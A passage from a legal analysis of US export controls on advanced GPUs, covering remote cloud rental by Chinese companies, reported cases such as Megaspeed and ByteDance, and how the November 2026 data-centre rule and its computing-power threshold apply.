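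Under an express allowance in the EAR, a licence to release technology, such as technical designs, to a company generally also covers its permanent, regular employees of other nationalities. This allowance covers only technology, and the same section has no matching allowance for affiliates that use licensed hardware. A tenant therefore cannot assume that its own approval extends to the rest of its corporate group.

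**Sale of the operator.** If a buyer acquires the GPUs and moves them into its own business, it becomes the new end user and generally needs a licence in the Emirates. If it buys the operator's shares instead, the company named in the licence still runs the same machines. BIS requires a new application after a change of ownership for shipments still to come, but has no equivalent requirement for GPUs that have already arrived.

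This leaves a gap when a D:5 company buys the operator. An exporter would then need a licence to send the operator another GPU, but it is debatable whether the existing GPUs have been transferred, since neither their immediate user nor their use has changed. The answer may be different once the parent starts using the GPUs itself. Either way, the new ownership is very likely a material change that the operator must report.

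**Moving equipment.** BIS does not require notice if the ultimate consignee changes its address within the country on the licence. An operator that moves to another building in the same city can generally take its GPUs along unless the licence ties them to a particular site. Sending them from the Emirates to Malaysia is a reexport and needs its own authorisation.

Connecting the GPUs to others usually requires no new licence under the general rules, because the user and the purpose can stay the same and the quantity on a licence limits only shipments. This changes if a licence condition prohibits the connection, or if the larger cluster serves a purpose that neither application mentioned.

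### Two readings of "commercial cloud services"

The application in the original example gives a fairly specific end use, "computing for local businesses". A foreign AI company is not a local business, so the operator would struggle to fit the 3,000-GPU lease within that description. If the application had said "commercial cloud services" instead, the lease would fit, because it is a commercial cloud service.

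Operators have good reasons to want such wording. Their customers may arrive and leave within hours, whereas a licence application can take 90 days or more. An operator that needed a licence for every new customer could not run an ordinary cloud business. BIS also knows what it is approving, and it can ask the applicant for more information, refuse the application or add a condition that excludes certain tenants. If BIS does none of these, the operator can fairly say that it is doing what it told BIS it would do.

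The same three words describe a shop testing a chatbot, a developer training one of the world's largest models, and a reseller whose customers nobody has checked. Even the word "commercial" excludes less than it seems to, since a military contractor can also be a paying customer. BIS is supposed to consider the reliability of each party to the transaction, and it can't assess a tenant it has never heard of. On a stricter reading, approving an end use does not approve every possible user, because a licence is also limited to the parties in the application. But this argument works only if tenants count as end users, which is the point in dispute.

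The operator's reading is more natural when the cloud serves a changing mix of small customers. It is much less convincing when a single tenant takes most of the capacity, because the operator is then supplying something close to a private data centre, which a reviewer might not have expected from the word "cloud".

The applicant can avoid much of the argument by defining the phrase in a letter of explanation, which forms part of the licence's scope. If the letter states that no tenant will have more than 10 per cent of the GPUs, leasing 3,000 of 4,000 GPUs to one tenant is plainly outside what BIS approved. An operator that already has a vague licence can ask BIS for an advisory opinion, which BIS is supposed to provide within 30 days.

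### GPUs that arrived without a licence

A British operator that lawfully imported its GPUs without a licence is not bound by an approved end use or licence conditions. If it changes from medical research to training language models, or replaces all its tenants, only the general restrictions on users and uses apply. BIS warns that the end user or end use may require a licence even when the destination does not, including for transfers within a country. The operator still may not knowingly transfer its GPUs to a company on the Entity List or for use in a nuclear weapons programme, but it can make most other changes.

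An operator's statements when it bought the GPUs may, in some cases, oblige it to report a later change of use. The ban on false statements to BIS covers those made "indirectly through any other person" in connection with an export. For example, if the operator told the seller that it would use the GPUs for medical research, and the seller relied on this in its export filing, the operator may have a duty to report a change. The argument for this duty is weaker if the seller only kept the statement in its own files.

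Chips can also come under a licence requirement after they arrive. Many buyers in Malaysia received GPUs without a licence before November 2026, but BIS now requires one for transfers within the country too, except to US-headquartered companies. A Malaysian operator that sells its old GPUs to a local competitor therefore generally needs a licence for the sale, although it needed none to import them. If it rents the GPUs to that competitor instead, the need for a licence depends on whether a new tenant counts as a new end user.

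## Why renting out GPUs escaped the licence system

The uncertainty over whether a tenant is an end user goes back to January 2009, when BIS told a company that selling computing power is a service, not an export. For more than a decade this made little difference to Chinese companies, which could generally buy the GPUs they wanted. After BIS restricted advanced GPUs in October 2022, these companies had a reason to rent them abroad instead. BIS added exceptions from 2023 onwards, but until the November 2026 rule an operator outside China usually needed no licence to rent GPUs to a Chinese company for commercial work.

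### The opinion of January 2009

An advisory opinion is a letter in which BIS tells a company how the EAR apply to the facts the company has described. In October 2008, a company asked BIS for one about "grid" and "cloud" computing, in which customers store data or run programs over the internet on someone else's machines. The company explained that the provider couldn't see which program a customer was running.

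BIS answered that the EAR do not cover the sale of computing capacity, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The machine stays where it is, and only the customer's files and the results cross the border. BIS decided that even if the results are controlled technology, the provider is not normally the exporter, because the customer gets the main benefit of sending them. By the same reasoning, a provider does not export an AI model when a customer trains it on rented GPUs and downloads it.

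Providers could rent out powerful computers without a licence, but BIS attached several limits. A provider that sends a customer controlled software has exported it, unless the software is publicly available. Unpublished manuals, instructions or consulting that teach the customer how to use the service can count as controlled technology, so the provider could need a licence to supply them.

The opinion also said that a US person needs a licence to provide any service that they know will directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere, even if the EAR doesn't otherwise cover the service. This was a weak safeguard because it depended on what the provider knew. The provider couldn't see the customer's programs, and BIS said the provider didn't have to ask about the customer's nationality.

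BIS could still restrict remote use through the terms of a computer's export from the United States. At the time, exporters could send many computers abroad under a licence exception called APP if nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria had no access to them, in person or over a network. BIS confirmed that such restrictions, whether from the exception or a licence condition, still applied if the operator used the computer for a cloud service. It made an allowance for clouds in which a customer's work could run on any of many machines and nobody could tell which. This allowance would rarely help an operator that rents out a fixed block of GPUs, since it knows which servers the tenant has.

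BIS could therefore have used any GPU licence it issued after 2022 to restrict who could rent the GPUs, without changing its view of cloud services. The greater difficulty was that many shipments needed no licence, so BIS had no way to attach conditions to them.

### The opinions of 2011 and 2014

Showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. In January 2011, BIS considered how this rule applied to cloud companies' foreign employees. Latham & Watkins' law firm briefing *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) explains that BIS did not require licences for foreign IT staff who could see customers' controlled data, because the cloud company was not the exporter of that data. Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) found it "a bit at odds" with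 normal export concepts to hold only the customer responsible.

BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (November 2014) concluded that an online shop does not export software when customers use a program on its server instead of downloading it, although there may be an export of technology. BIS also said that some foreign governments that needed a licence to receive certain encryption software did not need one to use it on a server in the United States. This closely parallels the later position on GPUs, because a customer could use remotely what it could not lawfully receive without a licence.

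Lawyers at the time disagreed about how well the opinions protected providers. DeButts (2014) wrote that the third opinion completed the explanation of how providers could legally serve customers abroad without export authorisation. National Law Review's *Cloud-Based Export Compliance* (2014) called the subject a "minefield for the unwary", because a provider could still accidentally trigger the rules by sending the customer something along with the service.

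The opinions were clear about the basic service, but each answered one company's questions on one set of facts. They also dealt mainly with the duties of providers rather than customers, as Latham & Watkins note. In June 2016, BIS added a cloud provision to the EAR. Under it, sending or storing unclassified technology abroad is not an export if the sender encrypts it to the required standard and does not intentionally store it in a D:5 country. The provision protects companies that keep data on foreign servers, but it does not address the computing power of those servers.

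### Why AI training made the difference

The customers in the 2008 enquiry wanted to store data or run ready-made programs. Export officials had more reason to worry about controlled software and technical data leaving the country than about who was using the processors. Export controls already covered some very powerful computers, but a Chinese company that wanted ordinary data-centre GPUs could usually buy them, so renting did not help it avoid any rule.

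The GPUs restricted by the 2022 chip controls are valuable to an AI developer almost entirely for what they compute, so the developer loses little by leaving them abroad. A company that rents a machine tool in Malaysia must still ship the finished parts home, but a company that trains a model there can download the result. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 100 billion parameters takes up about 200 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop drive.

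Before November 2026, US controls did not stop data centres from giving customers remote access to chips that would have required a licence to export to the customers' locations, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Critics called this the "cloud loophole", and the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to give BIS explicit authority over remote access.

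Nvidia saw such rentals as part of a strategy to maintain American leadership in AI, according to a Bloomberg investigation relayed by Thairath Online. A Chinese developer that rents Nvidia chips abroad still depends on American hardware, and the operator can cut off its access, which nobody can do once the chips are in China. The opposing argument is that a model trained on rented chips is just as capable as one trained on chips the developer owns. This objection is hard to answer because BIS's original worry about China's military modernisation concerned what the chips help to produce.

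### The headquarters requirement of 2023

The licence requirement for D:5 companies took effect on 17 November 2023. From then on, a Chinese company could not avoid the controls by having the chips shipped to a subsidiary in Malaysia.

The subsidiary could still rent the same chips from a Malaysian operator. The new requirement depended on who received the GPUs, and BIS had said since 2009 that cloud customers do not receive the hardware they use. The requirement therefore gave Chinese companies another reason to work through operators they did not own.

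### The May 2025 statement on training

On 13 May 2025, BIS issued the *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (2025), which it called an update to its earlier opinions. BIS warned that training AI models for companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau may require a licence, but only if the party concerned knows that the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

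An exporter with that knowledge may need a licence to ship GPUs to a data-centre company that will use them for the training. A US person may need one to support the training in any way, even if they supply no chips.

BIS also said that transferring GPUs an operator already holds within a country may require a licence if the "transferee" will use them for this kind of training. GPUs that arrived lawfully to run a chatbot can therefore come under a licence requirement years later. However, BIS did not say whether a tenant that only logs in is a transferee, so an operator could still argue, based on the 2009 opinion, that it had transferred nothing.

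The statement is also narrow. It does not cover a Chinese retailer that rents GPUs to train a shopping assistant, or most other commercial AI development. BIS wrote only about training, so another rule would have to cover the use of a finished model to analyse intelligence. The operator must also have knowledge, which is difficult to prove when a general-purpose model could serve both civilian and military users.

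BIS did make it riskier for operators not to ask questions. It said companies may not "self-blind" to avoid a licence requirement, and it published a list of warning signs and recommended checks. It also threatened to put foreign companies on the Entity List for training models that could support weapons or military intelligence, even if the companies had broken no rule.

### The May 2026 guidance

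In May 2025, the same month as the training statement, BIS accidentally created doubt about the headquarters requirement. The AI Diffusion Rule had absorbed that requirement for the most powerful chips. When BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, exporters could not be sure whether the older requirement still applied, as CM Trade Law (2026), a blog of the law firm Crowell & Moring, explains.

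BIS settled the matter a year later in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, which states that exporters still needed a licence to send these chips to D:5 companies in any foreign country. The requirement predated the AI Diffusion Rule, so the decision not to enforce that rule did not affect it. An exporter that had shipped GPUs to a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary in the meantime might therefore have broken the law.

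General Prohibition Ten could have required data centres that knew this to stop using the chips. BIS therefore assured "bona fide" data-centre operators that the guidance does not require them to stop the "ongoing use, storage, disposal, or servicing" of their chips. The assurance lasts "until further notice" and applies to operators whose activities are otherwise consistent with the EAR.

The assurance lets existing data centres keep running, but it does not make the original exports lawful. BIS did not define "bona fide", and it can withdraw the assurance at any time. The word "ongoing" may matter too. An operator whose GPUs were exported without a required licence can rely on the assurance fairly comfortably if it keeps serving the same tenants. If it gives one of them five times as many GPUs, BIS could argue that this is a new use.

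None of this affected a typical rental, in which an operator with no Chinese parent bought the GPUs and a Chinese company used them for commercial work. Journalists have described several large arrangements that appear to fit this pattern.

| Chinese tenant | Operator and location | Reported scale | Tenant planned before delivery? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Megaspeed, Malaysia and Indonesia | About 136,000 Nvidia chips imported by November 2025, for all customers | Not established |
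| INF Tech | Indosat, Indonesia | About 2,300 Blackwell GPUs | Yes, according to people familiar with the deal |
| ByteDance | Aolani Cloud, Malaysia | 36,000 B200 chips, most not yet in operation in March 2026 | Yes |
| Tencent | Datasection, Japan | About 15,000 Blackwell chips, not all for Tencent | Not established |

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that rents out GPUs in Malaysia and Indonesia. Its assets grew from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, and its revenue from nothing to $294 million, according to company filings cited in AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026). Thairath Online reports that Bloomberg used Malaysian and Indonesian customs data to find that Megaspeed had imported about 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025, and that more than half were Blackwell chips.

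The New York Times investigation *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (October 2025) used trade records to trace nearly $2 billion of Nvidia products to Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. Most came from the American arm of a Chinese company under US sanctions for supplying China's military. Tom's Hardware identifies the seller as Aivres, a Californian company connected to the Chinese server maker Inspur. As a US company, Aivres could lawfully buy Nvidia's chips and resell them if it followed the export rules.

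Bloomberg names Alibaba as a key customer of Megaspeed. *MegaSpeed*, a short review by Nanos, Nishball and Patel for the research firm SemiAnalysis, calls Alibaba the "primary customer", although the reviewers could not get access to Megaspeed's service to test it. US law at the time generally permitted the rental if Alibaba used the GPUs only remotely and for commercial work. The New York Times likewise described remote service to customers in China as "not necessarily illegal".

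The more serious suspicion is that some of the GPUs physically went to China, which would have required a licence. Tom's Hardware reported that Bloomberg had found Megaspeed imported more hardware than its declared data-centre capacity could account for. That mismatch justifies looking for the chips, but they could have been in storage or at undeclared sites. Nvidia said it had found no evidence of diversion.

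Since February 2025, Singapore's police have been investigating companies that bought servers and exported them through Singapore to Malaysia, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). The police want to know whether the servers then went somewhere else, contrary to what the companies had declared. Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, so the suspected offence there is making false declarations. The ministry says that the American server supplier Supermicro gave it only limited cooperation, and that US authorities have provided little help despite repeated requests.

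The US investigation began in 2024. The US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (November 2026) gives the official chronology. Commerce requested Nvidia's sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean officers visited Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

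Press accounts of that handover differ. Stanciuc (2026), in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*, relays a New York Times report that the inquiry stalled after Nvidia's lawyer intervened. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) attributes the pause to the Justice Department and adds that nobody had reported charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia as of 11 November. The two departments said they wanted to correct inaccurate reporting, but they did not say which reports they meant (Evertiq, *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed*, 2026) or how much Megaspeed had bought before Nvidia stopped selling to it.

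Megaspeed's legal position also depends on who owns it. If its ultimate parent was headquartered in China, exporters would have needed a licence for every advanced GPU they sent it after November 2023, regardless of who rented them. Company filings list a Singaporean parent, Swiftdata, and only two officers, both Singapore citizens. Nvidia denied that Megaspeed had ties to China.

The Ministry of Home Affairs, however, describes Megaspeed's then chief executive, a Hong Kong resident, as one of its "key controllers". In February 2026, the police found insufficient evidence that she had committed an offence over the declarations, but they concluded that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role. This raises doubts about how much the filings reveal, but it does not show that Megaspeed has a Chinese parent, because where a controller lives does not determine where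 a company is headquartered.

Megaspeed says it takes its export-control obligations "extremely seriously". It has hired an American law firm to take a census of its GPUs, according to The New Indian Express' *Megaspeed says probing chip export practices after Nvidia scandal* (2026). A complete census could largely settle whether GPUs are missing, but it would not show what Alibaba or anyone else had computed on them.

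In April 2026, Free Malaysia Today's *Bain Capital’s data centre unit cuts ties with Nvidia buyer* (2026) reported that Bridge Data Centres, one of Megaspeed's business partners, had replaced Megaspeed with another cloud company, Zenlayer, at its Malaysian site without waiting for the outcome.

### INF Tech in Indonesia

INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health care, gained access to about 2,300 Blackwell GPUs in Jakarta, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation relayed by Tom's Hardware. Even if each GPU had only the TPP of an H100, their combined TPP would be about 36 million, three times the threshold BIS later set in the November 2026 rule.

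Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, which built them into 32 rack-sized servers with 72 GPUs each. Aivres sold the servers for about $100 million to Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecoms company, which supplied the computing power to INF Tech. PC Gamer reports that Inspur owns a third of Aivres's parent company, and that the United States put Inspur on its trade blacklist in 2023 for alleged work on Chinese military supercomputers.

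According to Fudzilla, Indosat bought the racks in mid-2024, only after Aivres had found a Chinese customer, INF Tech. Indosat therefore bought them to serve a Chinese user, rather than turning to one after its original plans changed.

Lawyers told the Wall Street Journal that the arrangement was legal. Exporters needed no licence to send the chips to Indosat in Indonesia in 2024, and INF Tech used them remotely. The chips stayed in Indonesia, although some coverage said they had reached China. The legal analysis would change if someone involved had known that INF Tech's models were for weapons or military intelligence, but the reports describe only civilian applications.

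### ByteDance in Malaysia

ByteDance, the Chinese parent company of TikTok, has arranged a larger rental. In March 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that it was working with Aolani Cloud, a South-East Asian company, to install 500 Blackwell systems in Malaysia. The Online Citizen's *ByteDance deploying 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia* (2026) puts the total at 36,000 B200 chips worth more than $2.5 billion. That is about 16 times the number of GPUs INF Tech used in Jakarta.

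Aivres was again the supplier. Aolani told the newspaper that it was operating about $100 million of hardware, according to w.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* (2026). That is about 4 per cent of the planned value.

The reports do not allege that chips went missing or that ByteDance owned them. As described, the rental was lawful in March 2026, provided that Aolani was not itself a D:5 company and nobody knew of a prohibited end use. Any GPUs still undelivered in November 2026 came under the new rule's licence requirements.

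### Tencent in Japan

In December 2025, the Financial Times reported that the Chinese internet company Tencent was using much of the capacity of Datasection, a Japanese company that had moved from marketing data into AI data centres. The newspaper put Datasection's capacity at about 15,000 Blackwell chips and said Tencent had arranged access through an intermediary.

Exporters generally need no licence to send GPUs to a Japanese company in Japan, so Datasection had no approved end use to depart from. Delivering the same chips to Tencent's own Japanese subsidiary would have required a licence, but the headquarters requirement did not cover Tencent as a remote customer of a Japanese operator. The case shows that the gap extended beyond countries with weak export controls of their own.

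### Planned tenants and later growth

In the INF Tech and ByteDance rentals, the parties had the Chinese tenant in mind before most or all of the GPUs arrived, so these are not really cases of drift. A licence requirement at the point of shipment is well suited to such cases. BIS could have considered the tenant in advance if the shipments had needed a licence and the application form had included a question about remote users.

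Aolani's capacity in Malaysia was due to grow about 25-fold in value through new deliveries, and Megaspeed also grew by importing more chips. When growth requires new chips, BIS has another chance to intervene and Nvidia has another chance to refuse, as it did with Megaspeed in June 2025.

Public evidence that a customer's use grew on chips already installed is much harder to find. Alibaba may have taken a larger share of Megaspeed's GPUs over time, or Tencent a larger share of Datasection's, but nobody has published the contracts or usage figures that would show it. At Bridge's Malaysian site, one cloud company replaced another, and nothing in the report indicates that any particular user got more computing power as a result.

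Such growth is not necessarily rare. Journalists found these cases largely through customs data, trade records and people who knew about the purchases. When a tenant goes from renting 200 installed GPUs to renting 1,000, no customs office records the change, and the main evidence is an invoice that the operator and the tenant have little reason to publish.

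## The US rule of November 2026 on data centres

Since 19 November 2026, data centres outside the United States have needed a licence to supply large amounts of computing power from advanced GPUs to D:5 companies, even if those companies only use the GPUs remotely. BIS added this requirement to the EAR as § 744.24. The section covers new shipments, and also GPUs that arrived years ago if the data centre later takes on D:5 customers or gives them more capacity. It therefore settles some of the cases of drift that the older rules leave open.

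According to a press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the National Security Council and the Treasury drafted the rule and gave the order to issue it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Stan (2026) in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. BIS still has to interpret the rule, answer companies' questions and decide the applications.

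It is also an "interim final" rule, meaning it took effect before the public could comment. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the Commerce Department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to skip the usual consultation. Companies can comment until 19 January 2027, and BIS may revise the rule afterwards.

### Which transactions need a licence

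Section 744.24 applies to exports, reexports and in-country transfers of advanced chips, the servers that contain them, and related software and technology. These transactions require a licence if the party making them has "knowledge" that the items are for a data centre that will give a D:5 company "direct or indirect access to a significant volume of computing power".

The rule's test is where a data centre's customers have their headquarters, and BIS wrote that it covers data centres "wherever located". A data centre in Norway can therefore need a licence because of a tenant headquartered in Shanghai. Johnson describes the rule as restricting sales to data centres in countries under US arms embargoes, which doesn't match BIS's wording.

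Suppose a distributor sells 2,000 H100s to a Japanese operator. If the operator has mentioned that half of them are for a Chinese internet company, the distributor needs a licence. If the operator credibly says that it has no such customers, and nothing suggests otherwise, the distributor doesn't need one under this section. The distributor does have to ask, because BIS expects exporters and data centres to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in D:5 countries or Macau.

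A Chinese company has direct access when it signs a contract with the operator and logs in. Indirect access presumably includes renting through a reseller or a shell company. BIS also covers computing power supplied "to or for" a D:5 company, and "for" may matter as much as "to". If a Singaporean contractor trains a model on commission for a Beijing company, the contractor is arguably using the GPUs for that company, even if the company never uses them itself.

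Companies can't avoid § 744.24 by building the chips into a larger foreign product. The EAR normally exempt foreign-made goods that contain only a small proportion of controlled US content by value, an allowance known as *de minimis*. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains that § 744.24 removes this allowance for reexporters and transferors when anyone in the supply chain knows of the prohibited end use. The allowance would seldom have helped with an ordinary GPU server, because the chips account for so much of its price.

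BIS will review licence applications case by case. This is more lenient than the presumption of denial that usually applies when a D:5 company wants to buy the same chips. A Beijing company therefore has a better chance of getting permission to rent 2,000 GPUs in Malaysia than to own them there.

### 757 GPUs or 758

Computing power is "significant" if it exceeds 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the threshold falls between 757 and 758 of them:

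757 × 15,832 = 11,984,824

758 × 15,832 = 12,000,656

If the tenant in the earlier 2,000-GPU example is a D:5 company, § 744.24 requires a licence for its second lease, of 1,000 H100s, but not for its first, of 200. It takes fewer of the newer chips to reach the threshold. Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so 334 of them are enough to cross it.

The threshold limits capacity but not computation. A D:5 company may keep 757 H100s for as long as the operator will rent them, and at 40 per cent utilisation they would perform this much 16-bit arithmetic in a year:

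757 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.40 ≈ 2.99 × 10¹⁷ operations a second

2.99 × 10¹⁷ × 31,536,000 seconds ≈ 9.4 × 10²⁴ operations

That is enough to train a model with 100 billion parameters on about 16 trillion tokens. By contrast, a company that rents all 2,000 GPUs for 30 days needs a licence, although it performs only about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a quarter as many.

The threshold also does not adjust for better software. If the tenant keeps its 757 GPUs for four years and its methods become three times as efficient each year, as in the earlier cautious estimate, its total work over the four years will be 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 times that of the first year. At first-year efficiency, the same work would have taken about 3.8 × 10²⁶ operations.

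Measuring capacity is still useful because an operator can count GPUs before it signs a contract, but can learn how much computation a tenant has performed only afterwards, if at all. A cap on capacity also makes the largest projects impractically slow. At the rate above, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take more than ten years on 757 H100s.

### When the customers change after delivery

The rule's change-of-use clause applies most directly to drift. If a data centre outside the United States "starts providing" significant computing power to D:5 companies, directly or indirectly, after the original export, the change requires a licence even if no chips are added or moved.

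Suppose the operator with 2,000 H100s is in Japan and imported them in 2025 without needing a licence, so BIS approved no end use and set no conditions. A Chinese tenant rents 200 of them for the first year, then asks for 1,000. Under the older rules, the operator could agree unless it knew of a prohibited end use, such as weapons work. Under the new rule, it needs BIS's permission for the larger lease, even though it never needed permission for the GPUs.

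The clause treats the new supply as a change of end use, which the EAR already count as an in-country transfer. Morrison Foerster describes the GPUs as going from a use that § 744.24 doesn't prohibit to one that it does. BIS therefore doesn't have to decide whether every remote tenant is an "end user", a question that remains open for tenants outside the rule.

The operator should therefore have the licence before it supplies the 758th GPU. If it adds servers for its tenants automatically, as many cloud companies do, it will need a software limit that stops a D:5 customer from crossing the threshold without a licence.

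A tenant's ownership can also change while its computing power stays the same. If a Beijing company buys a Singaporean start-up that rents 1,000 GPUs in Japan, the start-up's staff may keep running the same programs on the same servers, but the data centre is now supplying 15.8 million TPP to a D:5 company. The operator may learn of the sale only from the news, so checking ownership once, at the start of the lease, isn't enough.

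The clause also narrows the gap left when a D:5 company buys the operator. Once the new parent uses more than 757 of the H100s for its own work, the data centre is supplying it with significant computing power and § 744.24 applies. If the parent leaves all the GPUs to the operator's existing French customers, it is less clear whether § 744.24 applies, because the operator is now a D:5 company but its customers are not.

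The table shows how the clause would probably apply to several changes at the Japanese data centre.

| Change after delivery | Supplied to D:5 companies | Licence under § 744.24? |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese tenant goes from 200 GPUs to 757 | 11,984,824 TPP | No |
| The same tenant takes one more | 12,000,656 TPP | Yes |
| A Chinese tenant keeps 700 GPUs for three more years | 11,082,400 TPP | No |
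| Two unrelated Chinese tenants take 400 GPUs each | 12,665,600 TPP together | Unclear, but safer to assume so |
| A Beijing company buys a tenant that has 1,000 GPUs | 15,832,000 TPP | Yes |
| A French tenant takes all 2,000 GPUs | None | No |

The word "starts" may limit the clause. It clearly applies to a data centre that goes from 700 GPUs for D:5 companies to 800, but going from 800 to 2,000 is not obviously a new start. If the data centre already has a licence, the answer should depend on what the licence allows, and BIS could state a maximum TPP. If an applicant describes its service only as "cloud computing for a Chinese customer", the earlier arguments about how specific an approved end use is would arise again.

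### Who has to apply

The exporter or reexporter normally applies for the licence for a new shipment. When the use changes, BIS places the duty to apply on the owner or operator of the data centre, "or other party making the transfer". The original exporter is generally not responsible for a tenant it had no reason to expect.

Morrison Foerster note that the control applies whether or not the person in possession of the item was a party to the original export. An operator that bought its GPUs second-hand and has never dealt with BIS must therefore still apply.

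The wording is harder to apply when several companies share the roles. A bank's leasing arm may own the GPUs, while a property company owns the building and a cloud company holds the customer contracts. The cloud company is the natural applicant because it decides who gets the GPUs. But BIS names more than one possible applicant, and the leasing company might reasonably want to see the licence before it allows the new use.

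Resellers make this even harder. Suppose the operator rents 1,000 GPUs to a Thai reseller, which rents 800 of them to a Chinese company. The operator is providing indirect access but may not know it. The reseller knows who its customer is, but has never possessed a GPU. The reseller could be the "other party making the transfer", but the operator would be unwise to rely on that if it never asked who the reseller's customers were.

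### Existing services have 90 days

Many data centres were already above the threshold when the rule appeared. BIS gives any that want to continue until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to obtain a licence. Those that don't obtain one will "face future export restrictions".

The deadline is tight because the operator must have the licence by then, not just have applied for it, and the review can take 90 days or more. An operator that spent December finding out who owns its tenants could file a complete application in January and still have no answer in time. It could instead reduce its D:5 customers to 757 H100s or end the service.

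It is less clear what happens to an operator that does nothing. The phrase "future export restrictions" suggests that BIS would block it from getting new chips, perhaps by adding it to the Entity List, instead of fining it for the service itself. For an operator that planned to expand, this could be worse than a fine. An operator that already has all the GPUs it wants would be less affected, at least until it needs spare parts.

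The 90-day period applies only to services that existed before publication. A Chinese tenant that had 300 GPUs in October and asks for 1,000 in December doesn't get it, because the data centre wasn't supplying significant computing power before the rule. Some shipments that were already on their way get a separate 30-day allowance.

### Shipments to five more countries

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, whoever the eventual users are. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser.

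This requirement covers tenants that the parties have planned for in advance. A purchase like Indosat's for INF Tech would now need a licence even if the tenant planned to use only 100 GPUs, well below the threshold in § 744.24. BIS could grant the licence on condition that the operator reports its remote users or excludes particular customers.

The exemption for US-headquartered companies covers only the licence requirement based on destination, and it depends on reports that Stan describes as monthly. An American cloud company in Malaysia can receive GPUs without a licence, but it still needs one under § 744.24 to supply 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company.

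BIS also intends to put pressure on governments. If a country tolerates evasion, the US response could include import restrictions, new licence requirements, a lower status in the export-control system, and Entity List designations for the companies involved. Most national export rules stop applying once the goods reach the customer, so this threat gives host governments a reason to care who rents GPUs on their territory.

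### How to add up the TPP

"Aggregate" could mean the sum of the chips that one customer uses, or the sum across all of a data centre's D:5 customers. BIS gives some support to the first reading when it describes the main control, where it refers to computing power for "an entity" headquartered in a D:5 country. It gives some support to the second when it describes the change-of-use clause, where it refers to "companies". The choice affects, for example, two unrelated Chinese retailers with 400 H100s each, which are below the threshold if counted separately and above it if counted together.

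The broader reading would be easier to enforce because an operator couldn't split one customer into several subsidiaries. But it would produce odd results in a large public cloud. Fifty small Chinese firms with 20 GPUs each would together need a licence, although none of them could train a large model. The operator might have to refuse the fifty-first customer because of the GPUs the others were using.

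BIS adds up capacity across sites if they are "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator that gives a Chinese tenant 500 H100s in Osaka and 500 in Tokyo, and runs the two sites as one system, supplies 15.8 million TPP. If the sites are independent, each supplies half of that. Nearly every cloud company has some network connection between its buildings, so the capacity BIS counts depends on how much sharing makes them a unified whole. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing they provide to D:5 customers from the rest.

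A tenant can also link facilities itself. It might rent 757 H100s from each of five unconnected operators, for a total of 3,785 GPUs and about 60 million TPP, and use its own software to train across them. The facilities are then working together, although no operator has joined them and each may be unaware of the others. If BIS treats them as linked, an operator would have to know about its tenant's other contracts to tell whether it needed a licence. If BIS doesn't, a well-organised tenant can get five times the threshold without anyone applying for a licence, although renting in small blocks makes the work slower and more expensive to coordinate.

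The same problem arises when companies take turns using the same GPUs. Suppose a Chinese company uses all 2,000 H100s for one hour each night. Its peak capacity is about 31.7 million TPP, but its average over the day is 1.3 million. If BIS counts the peak, the company needs a licence to perform about 10²⁴ operations a year, while another company can perform nine times as many on 757 GPUs without one. Counting the average would let a company use a very large cluster in short bursts and stay below the threshold. The peak seems closer to BIS's wording, because the company has access to all 2,000 GPUs, even if only briefly.

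### Queries, recommendations and other users

Many companies send queries to a finished model over the internet instead of renting GPUs. The model's owner runs the queries and charges by the amount of text. Because those queries run on GPUs, a Chinese bank that sends a million a day to a European company's model could be getting "indirect access" to computing power. BIS has said it is concerned about running advanced models as well as training them.

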